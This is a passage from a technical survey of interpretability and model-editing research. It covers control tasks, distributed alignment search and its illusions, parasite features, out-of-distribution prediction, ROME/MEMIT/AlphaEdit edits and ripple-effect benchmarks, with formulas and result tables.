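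In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to tell these apart, and *CausalGym* later adapted the idea to interventions. Hewitt and Liang gave each word an arbitrary label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. The test sentences were new but contained familiar words, the same combination that let the non-linear map succeed on random Pythia networks.

Others proposed reporting a probe's complexity alongside its accuracy, or using probes that need no labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled. Interventions were supposed to avoid this debate, because changing the model's behaviour seems to show that the model uses the information. The theorem shows that the same trade-off arises when choosing an alignment map.

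### Using a variable to predict errors elsewhere

Another way to test a variable is to see whether it can predict the model's mistakes in a new setting. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, located variables with DAS on ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly. They then changed details that shouldn't matter and tried to predict which of the model's answers would still be right. They mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and five tasks:

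- **Names:** give the name that isn't repeated in a sentence like the one about Juana and Kristi. The variable is that name's position.
- **Prices:** judge whether an item costs between two given amounts. The variables are the comparisons with the lower and upper limits.
- **Cities:** answer questions from RAVEL, where the variable is the city's country.
- **Exam questions:** answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, where the variable is the position of the correct option.
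- **Harry Potter:** follow an instruction to refuse certain questions, where the variable is whether "Harry Potter" occurs in the input.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, is an interchange intervention with the new input as the source. Suppose the new sentence is about Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu, with both names in Chinese characters. Huang and colleagues copy the position variable from it into several English sentences that the model is known to answer correctly. If the variable indicates the second position, the patched model should give the second English name each time. The more often it gives the predicted name, the more likely they judge the model's answer to the Chinese-name sentence to be right.

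The second method, value probing, avoids these repeated runs. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to recognise the variable's possible values, such as "first" and "second", within the subspace that DAS found. They score a new input by the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A low probability suggests that the state is near the boundary between two values or outside the range seen in training.

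They compared both methods with the model's confidence in its own output and with probes trained directly to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results after each change. The confidence column gives the best of four versions. The probe reads the last token of the prompt.

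| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, currency format | 96 → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Prices, typos | 96 → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names, other language | 98 → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Names, rephrased template | 98 → 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
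| Cities, other language | 90 → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities, other examples in prompt | 90 → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam, other option symbols | 65 → 60% | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Exam, distracting text | 65 → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer input | 97 → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased template | 97 → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

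Before any change to the prompts, the ordinary methods often did as well as counterfactual simulation. The last-token probe scored 0.955 on prices, compared with 0.907 for simulation, and confidence did slightly better than simulation on the exam questions. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and simulation to 0.856. The probe must have been relying largely on something that accompanied correct answers in the original prompts but not in the new format.

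Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings. The setting most relevant to the name split is the one with names in another language. Huang and colleagues found the position variable using familiar names, but swapping it still separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly in this setting. That would be unlikely if the subspace had only stored facts about the original names. The method had less of an advantage on the exam questions, probably because they cover many subjects and share little beyond the multiple-choice format.

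Subspaces with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but some in earlier layers had a high IIA and still predicted it poorly in the changed settings. Huang and colleagues think the model computes the variables in these earlier subspaces easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. If so, the variables may be real, but the model's errors arise later.

### Moving a subspace from one context to another

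Several papers from 2026 test the subspace itself in another context. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied sentences that give an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, a memory or a hypothetical situation. They trained DAS on one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", until swapping the subspace changed which colour the model gave. Then they applied the same subspace, without further training, to beliefs, past events and other contexts.

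They measure success with a transfer index:

$$\frac{\text{rate in the other context}-\text{rate for a random subspace}}{\text{rate in the training context}-\text{rate for a random subspace}}$$

An index of 1 means the subspace works as well in the new context as in its own, and 0 means it does no better than a random subspace of the same size. The index was 0.73 for Qwen 2.5, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon 3, all with about 3 billion parameters. Steele and colleagues had decided beforehand to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism, which Falcon's average only just reached. They present the transfer partly as an answer to the non-linear representation dilemma, because they wouldn't expect a subspace that had merely overfitted one context to control the others.

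The transfer is good evidence that the result does not depend on a cue such as the word "if". It is weaker evidence that the subspace records which context a colour belongs to, because the answer is always one of the same four colours. A subspace that held the colour the model was about to output would also transfer between contexts. This is more of a concern for Qwen, where the intervention was at layer 34 of 36, than for Pythia and Falcon, where it was nearer the middle.

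In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested this alternative for numbers. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model computed sums and differences from text or from a picture of the same expression. They used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace for each of the four combinations of operation and format, then tried each subspace on the other combinations. They scored transfer in the same way, from 0 per cent for a random subspace to 100 per cent for the new combination's own subspace.

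Moving between addition and subtraction within text or within images kept 77.3 per cent of the effect. Moving between text and images with the same operation kept only 53.2 per cent. Juan and colleagues then fitted a rotation and a single scaling factor to translate changes in one subspace into changes in the other. This raised the figure to 91.4 per cent on expressions they hadn't used for fitting. A random rotation failed, and scaling alone achieved almost nothing.

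A fitted rotation is also an alignment map, so it needs the same scrutiny as the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, although it is far more restricted. Juan and colleagues tested it further by chaining two rotations, one for the change of medium and one for the change of operation, to get from addition in text to subtraction in images. They hadn't fitted either rotation to that pair, but the chain kept about 80 per cent of the effect, almost as much as a rotation fitted directly to it.

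To check whether the subspaces held only the next digit, the researchers separated out the nine directions the output layer uses to choose between digits. They then swapped only the remaining 13 directions between two numbers with the same first digit. The model still wrote the shared first digit, but in 77.6 per cent of cases its second digit came from the other number. So the subspace also holds information about digits the model has not yet written.

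*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar transfer in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The model sees some worked examples and then names a concept from a description, such as "moon" for Earth's natural satellite. Xu and colleagues took the difference between the model's states for two concepts under one set of examples, applied a rotation learned from other concepts, and added the result to the model's state under another set. The effect was almost as strong as when they intervened within the same context, and far stronger than when they used a random subspace. They derived their subspace from patterns shared across layers, without training it to make interventions succeed, so it was less likely to have been fitted to the desired answers. But the change of context was small, because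 the task stayed the same and only the examples differed.

Direct reuse and fitted transfer support different claims about an edit. If a rotation fitted to the new context restores the effect, the two contexts organise the concept in a similar way. But a steering vector stays the same in every context, so an edit along the text directions in Gemma might lose much of its effect on images. Similarly, in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026), one of the two subspaces transferred inconsistently between domains when used directly, but much better on held-out data after alignment.

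## Can an edit transfer to new inputs and still miss the concept?

Testing on new names can expose an alignment map that has memorised the old ones. It is much less likely to expose an edit that links two directions when the model itself doesn't use the first to control the second. Such an edit will still transfer well if, in every sentence, the first direction varies with the concept and the second shifts the output.

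### One direction made from two unrelated ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a small network that outputs whatever number it receives. It turns the input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and then computes

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

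With a base of 1 and a source of 5, copying the third coordinate turns the base state (1,0,1) into (1,0,5), and the output becomes 5. Swapping along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected first coordinate with the dormant second one, gives the same output. The two states differ by 4 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second. The swap adds half of that 4 to each, which gives (3,2,1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This works for every base and source, so testing new inputs would not reveal that the third coordinate had stayed the same.

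Language models have room for many such directions. At each token, every layer adds two outputs to a running total called the residual stream. One is from attention, which moves information between tokens, and the other is from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 activations and a matrix then compresses them to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on anything later.

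Makelov and colleagues used the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 signals the position of the repeated name and that attention in layers 9 to 11 uses this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two sets of attention layers but contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in this MLP's activations and another in the residual stream just after it, then measured how much each swap reduced the model's tendency to favour the right name. A reduction of 100 per cent means that the model favours neither name on average, and a larger reduction means that it favours the wrong one.

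| What the swap copies | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying the MLP's whole state slightly strengthens the right answer, yet one direction inside it removes almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappears without the disconnected part. In the residual stream, the connected part does nearly all the work by itself. (Nothing there is strictly disconnected, so "disconnected" means having no effect on what three attention heads known to use the signal look for.)

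The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so the MLP direction generalised further than the name split requires. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect did not depend on what the MLP had learned in training.

Weight edits can rely on the same geometry. ROME adds a matrix $ab^\top$ to the matrix that compresses the MLP's activations, so an activation $x$ produces an extra output $(b^\top x)\,a$. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely reproduce this extra output by intervening on a single direction of the activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention produced less than a thousandth of the possible rise in the new answer's probability. This may explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't seem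 to store it, as Hase and colleagues had found.

Makelov and colleagues don't count a newly activated pathway against an edit, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But the edit's success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact. The researchers scored only the edited answer and did not check whether related facts changed with it.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the same diagnostic, removing the disconnected part, to the third coordinate of the small network. The direction (0,0,1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects it. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the second vector alone moves the output only to 1.8, a fifth of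 the way. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider obviously correct therefore fails the diagnostic.

The one-fifth figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The vector moves the output to 5 if it is rescaled to length 1, but so does the connected part of the illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps two fifths of its effect, more than the correct direction does. The diagnostic therefore can't pick out the illusory direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates lets the illusory direction take the role of the third direction.

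Wu and colleagues also make a broader argument from geometry. Earlier layers determine how states vary with the input, and that variation can include directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that captures the concept will usually have some disconnected part. This is a good reason not to treat every disconnected part as a sign of failure. It is less persuasive against the GPT-2 result, where copying the whole MLP state has no useful effect and the residual-stream direction passes the same diagnostic.

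Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 effect too small to matter. The MLP direction flips 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 per cent right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can exaggerate an effect, since lowering the right name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent removes about half of the preference but changes no answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three with this much influence would change the answer. Wu and colleagues got similar measurements when they repeated the experiment, flipping about 70 per cent of answers with the residual-stream direction and 4 per cent with the MLP direction, so the two groups disagree only about the interpretation.

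Wu and colleagues' criticism of another experiment is harder to answer. To show the illusion for facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction that always made the model give the source's answer would pass this test. Wu and colleagues expect such a direction to fail on any other facts, which would make the result ordinary overfitting.

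Geiger is an author of both the reply and the version of the illusion paper published in 2024, and the two groups agree on a fair amount. Both find the name's position in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it. They also recommend checking a direction by more than its effect on the output. The two groups still disagree about what to call an effect that appears only under intervention. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. That may be reasonable for someone studying what a network could do, but it doesn't support a claim that an edit changed a concept the network was already using.

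### Linking gender to verb number

The defence is weaker still when the two directions belong to different concepts. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues try to find their artificial link between a subject's gender and its verb's number in real language models. They define two kinds of direction in the space of states $h$:

- A **discriminative direction** $\psi_D$ separates inputs by a property. The product $\langle\psi_D,h\rangle$ is above some threshold $\delta_D$ whenever the property is present and below $-\delta_D$ whenever it is absent.
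- A **steering direction** $\psi_S$ controls an output. The model gives one output whenever $\langle\psi_S,h\rangle$ is above a threshold $\delta_S$ and the other whenever it is below $-\delta_S$.

An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses one direction to move states along a second, although the two are causally independent in the model. Sutter and colleagues don't fully define independence, but they offer two conditions, either of which should be enough: the two properties are unrelated in the training data, or movement along the first direction doesn't move the output boundary set by the second.

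To show that this is possible, they add one inert neuron to a model that handles verb number correctly. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so it never changes the model's output. They then take a direction at 45 degrees to both the neuron and the model's number direction, and replace the base input's component along it with the source's. If the base is "man" and the source is "woman", the neuron differs by 2 between them, so the swap adds 1 to the neuron and 1 to the number direction. If that is enough to cross the boundary between singular and plural, the model gives "man" the verb "are".

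Real models lack these added neurons, but they have directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task. The steering direction here is the one the model always uses for verb number. Because the steering direction does not have to be dormant, the parasite feature is more general than Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always make the link if both directions exist, are not parallel, and separate the states clearly enough. Such a map swaps one coordinate as follows:

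$$h'=h_b+\langle r,\;h_s-h_b\rangle\,w$$

An edit with separate directions for measuring and writing measures the difference between the states along $r$ and adds the result along $w$, at any strength, so it can measure gender and change number. A rotation, as in DAS, must measure and write along the same direction. It can still find parasite features, but only if the two groups of inputs are further apart than the first kind of edit requires.

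The experiments used a map barely more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the state and then applies a linear map to two coordinates. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, it made gender control verb number on 50 new pairs in Pythia with 1 billion parameters. In Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the map multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17 at its best layer, compared with 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did as well as the more flexible map, with factors of about 13 and 12, so restricting the map to rotations may not be enough.

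The gender result is implausible, but researchers take the second task seriously. It is to find the carry in two-digit addition, which linear methods had struggled to do. Swapping a carry for no carry should lower the answer by 10. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations fail to produce this change, but the more flexible map, trained on 34,400 pairs, succeeds on most of 1,000 held-out pairs. Sutter and colleagues argue that the map succeeds without finding the model's own carry variable, and they offer three checks.

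1. They moved states to every point of the two-dimensional plane the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. For a real feature, such as subject number, each group of inputs already lies in the region that produces its own output. In the carry plane, both groups lay in a middle region where nothing changes. One diagonal separated the groups and the other changed the answer.
2. They deleted the plane from the model's state. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1. Models can compensate for a deleted component, so this is strong evidence rather than proof that addition doesn't need the plane.
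3. They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every amount. A carry has no reason to change a sum by 7, so success at changing it by 10 says little about how the model adds.

Testing on new inputs did not reveal the problem with the feature in either task. A further experiment with Llama shows this more clearly, because the training and test sentences shared none of the nouns or adjectives that varied. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make a sentence's topic control its sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. Copying the feature from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into the same sentence about a concert should then make the model call the concert review negative. On held-out words, swaps between topics raised the odds of the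 target label over the other label about 37-fold. The link generalises because both halves of it do. Llama distinguishes food from entertainment for words the map has never seen, and it has a direction that changes sentiment.

This shows that a high score on new sums is not evidence that Llama has a carry variable. Llama might still have one and represent it non-linearly.

### States that no input produces

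In the example with the inert neuron, the swap leaves the neuron at 0, although every real subject sets it to −1 or +1. Copying values that the model actually produces avoids this problem only if the copy is complete, because a partial copy can combine two ordinary states into one that never occurs.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove for a simple case that copying a coordinate from one state to another can produce a state outside the normal range. In their example, the states for one class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. If the source is at $(r,0)$ and the base is at $(0,r)$, copying the first coordinate from source to base gives $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same will happen for any shape except a box whose sides line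 up with the coordinates. They also tested three methods on real models (a version of DAS, patching along a difference of means, and sparse autoencoders) and found that all three moved states away from their normal distribution.

This divergence need not matter. If a displacement $v$ satisfies $Wv=0$ for the next weight matrix $W$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$ and nothing later changes. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave unused, or changes behaviour in a way the test doesn't detect. A displacement that is harmless for a claim about the model's output can still be harmful for a claim about how a particular layer computes that output.

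As a partial remedy, they train the alignment map with an added term that keeps altered states closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering intervention accuracy. A modified version improved interventions on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. But staying close to natural states doesn't rule out a parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues point out that the model may often reach the altered state, just not from these inputs.

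### When a part has more effect than the whole

Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction removed 140.7 per cent of the preference, while the whole state that contains it removed 123.6 per cent. Muratore and Mathis's subspaces also sometimes outperformed a complete copy. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the excess comes largely from the objective used to train the learned part, so it is not good evidence that this part isolates the concept and leaves out interference.

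They use whole-state patching as the reference. It involves no training, so its effect can't come from a training objective. They measure effects on the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, and write $T$ for the change in these log odds when the whole input is replaced. Everything that affects the answer passes through the last state before the output, so whole-state patching there gives exactly $T$.

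Two dimensions are enough to see how a part can exceed this. Let the source state differ from the base state by $\Delta=(1,0)$, and let the gradient of the log odds be $w=(1,1)$, so that a small step along either coordinate raises the log odds equally. If we treat the log odds as linear in the state, copying the whole state changes them by $w\cdot\Delta=1$. A swap along a unit direction $d$ adds $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$ to the state and so has the effect

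$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

With $d=(\cos\varphi,\sin\varphi)$, this becomes

$$e=\cos^2\varphi+\sin\varphi\cos\varphi=\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\sin(2\varphi+45^\circ)$$

The maximum is at $\varphi=22.5^\circ$, halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, where $e=\tfrac12+0.707=1.207$. The swap there adds (0.854, 0.354) to the state, which changes the second coordinate even though it is the same in both inputs. The remaining part of the difference, at right angles to $d$, is (0.146, −0.354). Its effect is −0.207, because it moves the second coordinate back, and the two effects add up to 1. The swap scores above 1 because it leaves out this correction. The learned direction is no closer to the concept, which lies along (1,0).

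If the gradient is (0,1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, yet the direction halfway between has an effect of ½. This is Makelov and colleagues' illusion, with a disconnected first coordinate and a dormant second one. More generally, if every pair of inputs shares one gradient direction at an angle $\theta$ to the average change of state, the largest possible effect relative to the whole is

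$$\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state on tasks with two possible answers. The formula gives 3.3 for this angle. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer rises, so training moves the learned direction towards this maximum.

They tested this on 90 tasks, including those from CausalGym and RAVEL, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect on test pairs ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ across models.

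DAS often exceeded $T$ even on held-out data. It did so in all 13 cases on held-out templates for the two-name task, and in 223 of the 224 cases on RAVEL's test prompts where some direction could. Testing on new entities removes only the part of the effect that is specific to the training entities, so a push that works for all entities remains. In some other tasks, where the test sentences had a different construction or template, the excess often disappeared, so changing the input more can sometimes reveal the problem.

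Changing only the objective had a much larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalised departures from $T$ in either direction. Its median distance from $T$ was 3.0 per cent. They also tried CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026 because they considered objectives that maximise probability prone to overfitting. CDAS makes the same kind of swap but trains it to match the source run's whole distribution over next tokens, by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. This objective penalises making the source's answer too likely, and the median effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times $T$.

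Earlier in the network, matching the source's output is the wrong target, because a single location usually produces only part of $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a film review: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The table gives effects in a small Qwen2.5 model as multiples of $T$. The whole-state column uses the more favourable of two measurements, one from copying the location alone and one from copying it together with one other location. The last column repeats DAS with all later attention weights held at their base-run values.

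| Location | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

By layer 10, the state at "cherished" has little influence on the answer, but DAS still finds a direction there that nearly reverses the answer. Editing the state along this direction makes the final word attend more to "cherished", but copying the real difference between the reviews does not. Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations.

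CDAS does not solve this. At 4,630 locations, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in its more favourable form. DAS with cross-entropy still produced a significant effect at 4,300 of these locations, and CDAS did at 3,720. The cross-entropy effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$. DAS did stay close to the reference when it used a squared error that targeted each location's whole-state effect.

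The comparison also changes how to interpret CausalGym, where the published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for whole-state patching. CausalGym also reports scores after subtracting performance on its control task, and on those DAS beats whole-state patching on the typical task only in the two smallest of nine models. Benchmarks that count correct answers can miss the excess entirely, because once whole-state patching gets every pair right, a stronger effect can't raise the score.

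Whole-state patching provides a reference for the size of an effect, but it can't establish that a direction holds the concept. It works most directly when the desired answer is the source input's own answer. With the carry, copying the whole state would also copy the source's other digits. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only interchange interventions, and they caution that their numbers don't apply to steering vectors or weight edits, for which no equivalent reference exists yet.

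## When one fact is edited, do the facts that follow from it change?

Ripple-effect tests check whether a weight edit also changes the facts that follow from the edited one. If an edit changes who the model says the musician Prince's siblings are, every answer that depends on his siblings should reflect the change. Standard editing methods do not aim for this directly, because their calculations include only the facts to change and the facts to keep.

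### How the methods write a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, or rank-one model editing. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, they first gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the tokens of the subject's name. They then restored the original activation at one token and layer at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the name's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, and most of this recovery came through the MLPs.

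ROME therefore edits one MLP in the middle of the network, using the steps already described for the Darrieux edit. It averages the activation at the name's last token, $k$, over 50 random openings, so that the result doesn't depend on a single sentence. The search for the target vector, $m$, includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a". The change to the matrix $W$ is then

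$$\Delta=\frac{(m-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

where $C$ summarises the activations that reach $W$ in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $W+\Delta$ by $k$ gives exactly $m$. For any other activation $k'$, the output changes by

$$\Delta k'=\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}\,(m-Wk)$$

so the edit acts in proportion to how closely $k'$ resembles the name's activation. Directions that are common in ordinary text count for less. The question doesn't appear in the formula. Since a token can draw only on the tokens before it, a sentence that starts with "Danielle Darrieux" gets the same altered vector whether it goes on to her mother tongue or her birthplace. Later layers have to work out where the new information is relevant.

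*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the approach to thousands of facts with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers. With the names' activations as the columns of $K$ and the target vectors as the columns of $M$, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for each layer as

$$\Delta=(M-WK)\,K^\top\,(C+KK^\top)^{-1}$$

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires the matrix to output the target exactly, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise. For a single fact, MEMIT's formula produces a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the intended change, where $s=k^\top C^{-1}k$.

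*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to reduce the damage to other facts. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give its formula as

$$\Delta=RK^\top P\,\big(K_pK_p^\top P+KK^\top P+I\big)^{-1}$$

where $R$ is the required change in output and $K_p$ holds the activations used in earlier edits. The matrix $P$ keeps only directions that are nearly absent from a large sample of existing knowledge, so the update has almost no effect on that sample. This protects old facts, but it gives the edit no help in reaching the facts that should change with it.

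### The first scores

Meng and colleagues created CounterFact to score such edits in three ways. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the edit's own prompt. The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts like the one about Montesquieu's mother tongue on which the old answer remains more probable, as it should. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 100, 96.6 and 10.3 per cent, so the fine-tuned model had largely learned to give the new answer for everyone.

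Comparing the probabilities of two answers is a lenient test, because the model might write neither. Park and colleagues made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using only facts the model already knew. Specificity was 72.7 per cent when they compared probabilities, but 31.0 per cent when the model had to generate the original answer.

Longer generated text makes an edit look more successful. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. The edit clearly affected more than the edited sentence, but a tendency to produce medical words after "Curie" could have had the same effect.

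Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers, where their noise experiment had located the facts, and took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues disputed the link between where a fact is located and where edits work in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Cao, Wang and Schütze cite that paper in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) as showing that locating a fact this way is a poor guide to where an edit will work. If an edit succeeds somewhere other than where the model normally recalls the fact, the model may still answer some questions with the old value.

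### Asking about the consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits with questions about related facts. One edit adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of Prince. The table shows how the paper's six criteria apply to this edit.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
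|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Composition I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
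| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Preservation and relation specificity test what should stay the same, and the other four test what should change. Composition II is especially useful for detecting edits that rely on a surface cue. The right answer is the name that the edit trained the model to produce, but the question never mentions Prince, so an edit that had only tied "Carminowe" to "Prince" would not be triggered.

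*MQuAKE* (2023) uses longer chains. Suppose an edit makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister. To answer "When was the prime minister of the UK born?", the model must use the edited fact and then recall Starmer's birth year. The edited fact comes second in "Who heads the government of the country where Big Ben stands?", because the model must first identify the country. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), the benchmark has 3,000 cases with two, three or four steps, plus 1,868 cases with one edit each that reflect real changes over time. Each case includes three wordings of its question.

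A model can answer a multi-step question correctly even when its intermediate answers are wrong, so *PokeMQA* (2023) also checks those. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 two-step questions that use the edit in the first step from 359 that use it in the second. It also tests each step by itself, which can show whether a wrong final answer comes from the edited fact, the other fact or a failure to combine them.

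### Scores in 2023 and since

The first results were poor, with average accuracy on the six criteria between 38 and 66 per cent across the four models whose weights Cohen and colleagues edited. Aliases were the exception, at 86.8 per cent or more in every case. On GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5 per cent on logical generalisation and about 38 per cent on each kind of composition. Accuracy was lower for popular subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 per cent on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues attribute this gap to popular subjects having more facts connected to them.

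In most of the failures, the edit had disturbed the related fact without correcting it. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to Llama, the model gave the old answer in 20.5 per cent of cases. It gave a non-answer, such as "a mystery", in 45 per cent and another wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

On *MQuAKE*'s real-world changes, every method except fine-tuning made almost all its edits to GPT-J successfully, but accuracy on multi-step questions fell well below that of the unedited model, and fell further with more edits. Having the model write out the intermediate steps helped considerably. Based on ROME's formula, this may be partly because writing "the founder was Prince" before answering puts the name in the text, where its activation can trigger the edit.

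Newer methods and models still have this problem. The table shows accuracy in per cent from two recent tests on the popular subjects in RippleEdits.

| Test | Method | Edit itself | Aliases | Logical generalisation | Composition I | Composition II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | AlphaEdit | – | 100 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 0 |
| | SUIT | – | 100 | 25.7 | 49.7 | 0 |
| | MEMIT | – | 13.1 | 18.8 | 25.6 | 0 |
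| Cao and colleagues, Llama 2 | ROME | 99 | 73 | – | 20 | 4 |
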